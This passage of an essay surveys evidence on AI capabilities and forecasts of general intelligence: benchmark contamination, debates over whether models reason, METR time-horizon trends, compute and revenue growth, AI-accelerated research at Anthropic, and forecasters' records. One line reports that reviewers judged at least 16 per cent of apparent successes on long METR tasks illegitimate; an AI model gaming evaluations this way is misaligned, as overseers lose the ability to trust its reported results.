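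Flawed tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct work, while memorised answers raise it. The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model had trouble with. But if none of the 82 flawed problems can be passed fairly, the highest fair score is 418 of 500, or 84 per cent. Scores near 80 per cent were close to that limit, so small differences between the top models probably meant little.

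Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared. It includes private code that models could not have seen, but its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination accounts for an unknown part of the drop. They also cite an analysis which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. This inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. With 20 such versions, each with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 19 points too high.

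These are good reasons to distrust many individual scores. But a model can't have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data, because none existed, and flawed tests can't explain why independent proof checkers accept the proof.

A model can still have learned ideas from unpublished work. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a co-author of a new paper on the Jacobian conjecture. He said that a draft had been online since January 2025 without his knowledge, and that he understood AI models had since ingested it. According to the same account, the paper, whose authors include Ofer Gabber, proves the conjecture for a restricted class of maps. It therefore did not contain the counterexample, but a model could have learned useful techniques from it. Human mathematicians also learn from one another's drafts, so this matters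 more for who deserves credit than for whether the model solved the problem.

The same reply works outside mathematics wherever the answer is new and someone can check it, for example when a program has to meet an exact specification. It is much weaker for claims about advice, planning or management, where no program can reliably check the answer. *Understanding AI* suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written software causes high maintenance costs and outages, but concede that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. That fits the results in mathematics, where automated review was available.

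### Do these systems reason at all?

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested language models trained to write out their reasoning on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder, instead of on benchmarks. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the General Problem Solver had handled with three discs in the 1950s. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and ten discs take 1,023. The models did well with a few discs, but by ten their accuracy had fallen to about zero, and including the solution method in the question did not help. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might not have general reasoning abilities.

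Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He had written it partly as a joke and later admitted mistakes in it, but it identified a serious flaw in Apple's study. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, requires several pairs of people to cross a river in a small boat under strict rules about who may be left with whom. A boat that holds three can never take more than five pairs across, yet Apple's researchers included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted the models' failures as errors. Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space to list so many Hanoi moves. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote it correctly. This is weaker evidence, because that program appears in many textbooks.

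Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when given solvable versions. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves a few at a time, so limited output space only partly explained the difficulty.

A small error rate would produce much the same collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the eight-disc puzzle 77 per cent of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36 per cent of the time, and the 15-disc puzzle practically never. A person writing out the 32,767 moves for 15 discs by hand would probably make a mistake too. However, solution length doesn't explain every failure. In Apple's experiments, models made about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row yet failed River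 Crossing puzzles with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen far fewer examples of River Crossing in training, which is plausible and would mean that performance depended partly on familiarity with the puzzle.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on a small, cheap language model had solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each call to the model chose one move from the current position, and the system repeated the call until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the experiment tested reliable execution, not the ability to find a solution.

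Reliable execution is a strange test of reasoning on its own, because a ten-line program can pass it when most people can't. If reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from premises, a system that finds a new disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is reasoning, whatever happens inside it. Some critics expect more, such as applying a known rule without slips or handling an unfamiliar puzzle as well as a familiar one, and they were right that the models of 2025 fell short. But their results do not show that language models can only repeat what they have seen.

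## What do present forecasts of general intelligence rest on?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that general intelligence is decades away. Forecasts differ partly because people read the evidence differently and partly because they give dates for quite different machines.

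### Different milestones

Few published forecasts are specifically about a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast, gives dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Two earlier publications from the same project, *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concentrated on a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. Another milestone, high-level machine intelligence, comes from a survey of 421 people, mostly with a few years' experience in AI, whose answers Epoch AI reviewed.

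| Milestone | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, in early 2026: even chance by mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026: likely in 2027 |
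| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so able to do all white-collar work | November 2026: 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, apparently including physical work | 2025 survey: half expected it by 2030 |

High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, so a system with no robot body could do all office work and still fall short of it. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a question on general AI that also requires physical work, since the system must assemble a model car as well as pass a two-hour Turing test.

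A Superhuman AI Researcher does not have to be general. Forecasters care about it because they expect it to quickly build better AI systems that would then do everything else. Nobody has been able to test this further prediction.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

The best-known argument extrapolates a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The hundred or more tasks come from software, machine learning and computer security, and professionals with an average of about five years' experience have done most of them. METR runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time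 horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In 2025 METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year on a larger set of tasks. METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

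Anyone can turn this into a date:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. The horizon must grow 50-fold to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. That takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | July 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
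| A work year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |
| Three work years | January 2029 | November 2029 | February 2031 |
| A hundred work years | July 2030 | January 2032 | January 2034 |

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work year after 16 months and become infinite after 36, because the doubling times (3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on) add up to 36 months. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve of this kind. It also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks just like steady doubling, so the data can't rule out a ceiling.

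The least certain number in these forecasts is the horizon an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the required horizon from three years to one. No observation had shown that one year was right. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from horizons had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate the speed-up AI gives programmers.

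The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test contained few tasks that long. It spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest doubling rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate. The November update includes longer tasks, but its full title still includes a warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

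Even a perfect measurement would cover only well-specified tasks that a program can score. METR's professionals also lack the background an employee would have, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. The gap between the two equals about 20 months of progress at the latest rate.

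A constant gap of a factor of two or three between the test and ordinary work delays the dates in the table by only four to six months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by seven to 11 months if they double every seven. Redwood Research thought the gap was not growing quickly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is. He reports that, in OpenAI's own work, the length of task its systems could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend imply. His data cover only five months, and he had none comparable from Anthropic. But if he is right, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the formula assumes, and its dates are much too early.

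Judgement is a further difficulty. Faisal reports that in METR's November results, no model reached the human standard on open-ended work without a checkable answer. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argued in 2025 that the trend was weak evidence about general intelligence, and that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The first claim still holds, but the second is now much weaker because the trend is about twice as fast.

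### More computation, and the money to buy it

Horizons have grown while developers kept buying more computation, so forecasters also ask how long that can continue. Revenue pays for some of it and helps developers raise the rest from investors. Epoch AI's figures show the annualised revenue of the leading American developers growing from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

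This growth can't last long. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, and $100 billion growing 4.8-fold annually would exceed that by early 2031. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. If the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year from a rough 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, they will reach about 3 × 10²⁸ by 2030, which is within that limit.

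The argument supports several more years of fast growth in computation, followed by a slowdown. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from computation should put a fairly high chance on human-level AI in the next few years, and a lower chance on each year after growth slows.

Some of the recent pace may end earlier. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computation. If that share rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in two years while the total grows 3.6-fold a year, computation for reinforcement learning grows about 25-fold a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. METR's figures showed no such slowdown by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also suspected that Claude Mythos's strong results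 came from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not repeat.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, to typical dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese journalist 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the change mainly to shortages of power, data centres and chips. But the project itself said that much of the change came from expecting AI to help less with AI research.

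The weakest step in this argument is the one from computation to general intelligence. More computation reliably makes models better at predicting text, and usually better at tests. Nobody knows how much would be enough for a general reasoner, and estimates of the brain's computing power don't settle it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, extending past trends will give dates for general intelligence that are too late. Companies had said for some time that AI was doing this work, and in 2026 outsiders were first able to examine it closely.

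METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of their report. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

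METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues use this figure of 1.7, and it influences their November forecast more than any other estimate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

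They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the software speed-up gained per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
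| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of these methods start from Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them. METR's estimate also strongly influences the last method, which discards nearly all of its model's runs because few of them came near 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

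METR's estimate depends heavily on how the index is analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so in that case there is little reason to move a forecast by years.

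Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR also noted that its estimate could be too low if automation speeds up more research.

The 80 per cent is a guess that outsiders can't check. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential methods from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some METR researchers disagreed with each other, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but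 that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Other evidence points the same way but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. But if programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's economic models, which assume that the new code is as good as the old, all showed researchers working more than twice as fast. Some of his colleagues disagree.

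Controlled experiments give smaller effects, though for earlier systems and different people. In early 2025, experienced developers of open-source software took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports a later round in which developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most had dropped out of the experiment. Self-reports are poor evidence. METR gave very little weight to a casual poll in which some Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

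Making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of less than 1.7, because experiments need computation as well as people. That is why Lifland and colleagues regard a 1.7-fold gain in progress itself as so significant.

The forecast also requires the speed-up to keep growing. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people, and that AI made few contributions fully autonomously. Progress could stall at that stage if research taste is much harder to automate than programming.

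There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of METR's findings but puts the chance of that at a little under 50 per cent. The project's forecasts have also shifted, which is a reason for caution about its dates. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his prediction back to around 2030. Lifland's median for the researcher was also about 2030 until November, when he changed it to 2027. All the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

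### How recent forecasters have done

Forecasters' recent accuracy on questions with clear answers is some evidence of how far to trust them on questions without clear answers. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
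| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores well, but underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. They were also unusually optimistic about AI. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the year's questions than those who expected it later. People with the same view of next year's test scores can disagree completely about general intelligence. Erdil, for example, has a long timeline because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards general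 intelligence.

Wider groups of forecasters did worse, mostly because they underestimated progress. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, close to the 97 per cent he had expected in 2030.

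Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. AI experts came closer but also expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did so in 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

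Heads of AI companies, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also expected progress too soon, and events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was about $65 billion.

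Cotra's earlier forecast, based on the brain's computing power, had also erred towards late dates. Her forecasts for 2026 are recorded in more detail. In January her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought this was far too conservative, and by November the horizon was about a work week, near the top of her range.

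The same bias appeared before 2025. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but it scored 50. On Metaculus, the typical forecast for general AI went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away by early 2025. At least one of those two forecasts was badly wrong, but only the arrival of general AI can show which.

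This record is a reason to doubt claims that AI is always overhyped, but it is weaker evidence that today's forecasts are also too late. Many forecasters missed for the same reason. Progress sped up after 2024, and they waited to see whether the faster pace would last. Todd gives this as a main reason for his own errors. The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later in December 2025, shortly before the fast results of 2026. Forecasters who now extend the fast trend could likewise be wrong if progress slows.

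Forecasts of AI's economic effects have often been too early, even when the forecasters were right about the technology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists and make the profession obsolete. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a 2026 interview in which he called this prediction "way early." He explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people.

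### The case for a longer wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalised this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and people and organisations learn to use the products. The last two stages are limited by how fast institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests cover the parts of a job that are easy to test. Passing a bar exam is weak evidence that a system can practise law. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they don't regard general intelligence as a threshold that would bring sudden change.

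The economic evidence so far fits their view. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on output or employment. The $100 billion in revenue is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, concedes that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds the lack of growth or job losses more puzzling for that reason.

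This is a good argument against expecting an economic transformation by a given year but a poor one against expecting human-level AI by then, because a machine can exist before many people use it. It also has little force against the argument from automated research, because an AI company can use its systems on its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. The claim about tests does apply there, and the evidence from OpenAI and Google that Naam cites suggests that real research at those companies is much messier than benchmark tasks.

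A second group doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence. In a 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with 475 participants, 76 per cent of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Someone could give that answer while expecting a new approach soon. The successes since then do not refute this view, because developers have added much more reinforcement learning and computation per question, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. But published researchers' forecasts about famous mathematical problems were about 28 years too late, so their pessimism about general intelligence deserves less weight than their expertise would suggest.

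Some of the best-known researchers in the field have named ideas they think are missing. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that predicting text will not give a system an adequate model of the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the years of scaling were giving way to a new period of research, because models generalise much worse than people. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Others emphasise learning on the job. An employee improves over months of work, while a model's network normally stays fixed after training, though the model may keep notes. A small example is that Claude did not know about the counterexample it had helped to find.

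One reply from forecasters who expect general intelligence soon is that each of these gaps may close gradually, as several supposed barriers have. Models in 2026 produce new ideas in mathematics, which many researchers had thought would take decades. But a proof checker can reject bad mathematical ideas quickly and with little computation, whereas testing a new learning method may take months and a great deal of computation.

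Their other reply is that AI systems might find the missing ideas themselves. Then the sceptics could be right that a new idea is needed but wrong that it is far off. This depends on whether AI acquires research taste, which Lifland and colleagues extrapolate in a straight line. Their model's typical estimate, which is not a measurement, is that AI had about the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A direct test would have AI systems and good researchers choose experiments, then compare how well those experiments work. The companies are best placed to run it, and much of what METR saw inside Anthropic is still secret.
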